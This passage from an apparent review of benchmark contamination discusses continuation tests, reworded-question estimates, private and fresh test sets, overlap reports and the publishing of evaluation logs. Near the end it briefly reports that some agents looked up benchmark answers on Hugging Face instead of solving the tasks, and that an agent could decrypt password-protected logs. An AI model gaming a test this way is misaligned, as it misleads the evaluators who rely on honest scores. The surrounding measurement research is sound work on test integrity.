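The counts for OpenBookQA also suggest that the answers came from an official source. ERNIE reproduced 85.6% of the questions with all their options, and 85.4% with the official answer as well, a difference of about one question out of 500. If the answers had come from a chatbot that got 3% wrong, about 13 of the reproduced questions would have had wrong answers. So these tests show no sign of leaked transcripts.

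The paper also recalculates each model's average score with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base falls only from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorized. The adjusted score also still includes any leaks that the test missed.

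Continuation tests suit models that learned whole pages in pretraining. A student model fine-tuned only on replies was not trained to write the questions, so a test that looks for question text will probably miss what the student learned from transcripts.

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave seven models the start of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether they could complete the text. Earlier work had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly from the first 60% of the words. A model distilled from it with DeepSeek-R1's solutions completed only 2.6%. Anand regards this as consistent with hidden contamination, but not as proof of it.

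The same test can wrongly suggest a leak when little of the problem is left to complete. Given 80% of each AIME 2026 problem, the seven models exactly completed 6.2% of the problems on average, even though all seven were released before the contest. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can easily guess. Given 60% of each problem, the models completed none exactly.

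A continuation test for transcripts would work better if it gave the student model the question and the first lines of the shared reply. The tester could then compare the student's continuation with the rest of the transcript, and with new replies from the same teacher to control for style.

### Rewording the questions

Detectors try to establish whether a question leaked, but benchmark users mainly want to know how much the leak raised the score. A common way to estimate this is to compare accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on reworded ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this method using existing results from versions of Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, that other researchers had fine-tuned on test questions.

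Rewording a question can make it harder. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean base model's drop. The remaining gap averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the original test and −1.2 points for models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions.

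The method can miss contamination in models trained on the reworded test. Their gap was −9.1 points, which would make a heavily contaminated model look clean. Comparing the reworded questions with newly written ones revealed the leak, with a gap of 33.4 points. The method could easily miss leaks from transcripts too, because users retype questions and teacher models restate them in their own words.

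Xiao and Cheng also compared 47 public models and found that rewording the questions hardly changed the models' ranking. They conclude that contamination was mostly uniform across these models. That conclusion depends on the assumption that rewording removes most of a leak's benefit, though newly written questions gave a similar ranking.

### How much a reworded test misses

Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested that assumption in *CleanScore*, using a method that does not need a clean base model. They wrote 100 new questions, kept them private and reworded them in the same way as the benchmark questions. No model could have memorised the private originals, so any drop in score after rewording them estimates the effect of rewording alone.

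They used this method on five open models, with 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. None of the models met their criteria for an advantage on the original wording. But in simulations, the criteria detected a real 10-point advantage only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, so the method could easily have missed contamination.

They then contaminated four small models on purpose by fine-tuning them on 100 GSM8K questions. Compared with questions that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen. The comparison would reveal only the 6-point difference. By this estimate it misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. (At 113%, the model would gain more on the reworded questions than on the originals.)

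The first attempt to plant a leak on ARC failed. The training examples ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A.", but the test measured which option's text the model gave the highest probability. Fine-tuning made the model favour whichever option came first, and accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. When Opoku and Banahene replaced the letter with the text of the correct option, accuracy on those questions rose by 49 points relative to the other questions. They had committed to running no ARC studies after the first, and they report both results so that readers can discount the second.

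The failed study suggests that transcripts in which the teacher's reply ends with only a letter may barely raise a student's score, or may even lower it, on a test that scores the options' text. So an experiment that found no gain from such replies would not show that replies that include the answer's full text are harmless.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used a more closely matched comparison. Each of its 2,048 programming tasks had four possible values, and a private fact determined which was correct. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest. Every task therefore had one result from an adapter trained on its fact and one from an adapter that was not.

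The table compares the gains in percentage points. For CleanScore's ARC study, the reworded questions kept the original answer options.

| Experiment | Leaked wording | Reworded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanScore, GSM8K, four models | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| CleanScore, ARC, one model | 49.0 | 51.0 | −2.0 |
| LeakScale, Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| LeakScale, Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | −0.3 |
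| LeakScale, Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 0.4 |
| LeakScale, Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

On ARC, the memorised answer text was still among the options. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options too, the gain fell to 24 points, so about half of the effect remained.

The LeakScale gains are small given that each fact appeared 64 times in training. Unexposed models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing, so the gains correspond to copying rates of about 4% to 14%. Singh also ran the adapters at less than half their normal strength, which probably weakened the models' recall.

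A student that learned from a worked solution can succeed on a reworded question in two ways. In the bag example, it may associate the answer 3/5 with the situation rather than the exact wording, or it may have learned to add the probabilities of the two possible orders, which also works on the new version. Either way, its scores rise on both versions, so the gap between them understates the leak's effect.

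No method could lead a student to the private fact in the LeakScale tasks, yet the gains stayed almost the same when the questions were reworded. Success on a reworded question is therefore not evidence that a student learned a method. Changing the numbers is a better test, because a memorised 3/5 will then be wrong. But a student that learned the method from the transcript will also pass, so this test misses part of the leak's effect.

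LeakScale's design could measure more of this effect with real transcripts. Two copies of a student model would each train on solutions to a different half of a benchmark. Methods learned from one half might help with the other, so the comparison would also need a third copy trained on neither.

### Fresh and private questions

The simplest way to keep a test question out of transcripts is to keep it private. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that this prevents only one of five kinds of contamination, where the question itself reaches the training data. A model may still have read the source the question is based on, learned the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict, or practised on many questions with the same pattern. An agent may also find the answer during the test.

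Outsiders also have trouble checking private questions, so errors in the answer key may last longer. If the evaluator tests a model through its company's service, that company still receives the questions.

Fresh questions are easier to inspect, but someone has to keep writing them, and scores from different years are harder to compare. The questions can also become contaminated as soon as people discuss them. Even a new contest may overlap with older material. Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest.

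### Overlap reports

Developers could also publish what their filters found. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score, with fields for the groups of questions tested, the effort allowed per question, the contamination checks and whether the test used newly generated questions. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry. They audited 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the audit's detailed percentages are less reliable.

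A developer that already filters its data can produce such reports with little extra work, but they cover only the leaks that the filter can find. For transcripts, a useful report would give, besides the number of overlapping questions, the number of matches with an attached solution, the model that wrote each solution if known, and the share of final answers that agree with the answer key.

### Publishing evaluation transcripts

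Researchers also publish transcripts of models answering test questions. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for agents, which use tools such as web browsers to complete tasks. They shared the logs of all 21,730 runs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The logs showed that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers on the website Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

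Public logs also let outsiders check the leaderboard itself. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) used only released files to find four errors across this leaderboard and another, τ²-bench. One was a fault in the grading program that made general-purpose agents look much worse than specialised ones on an airline customer-service test. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and Su (2026) examined nine of the leaderboard's configurations for routes contamination could take. They judged none of the routes closed and confirmed incidents in four configurations, but could not establish that contamination had raised any score. Restricting access to the logs would make such checks much harder.

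Publishing the logs as an encrypted file with the password beside it is a reasonable compromise. People can still read the logs, but an ordinary crawler collects only scrambled text. Decrypting the file takes readers little effort, though the protection fails if someone posts the decrypted contents elsewhere. An agent that can run code could also use the password to decrypt the file.

As a stricter measure, researchers can release the logs only to people who agree not to repost them, as Bahuguna did with replies to GPQA questions. Someone then has to handle the requests, and fewer outsiders will look for errors. Neither measure stops a member of the public from pasting a problem into a chatbot and sharing the link.
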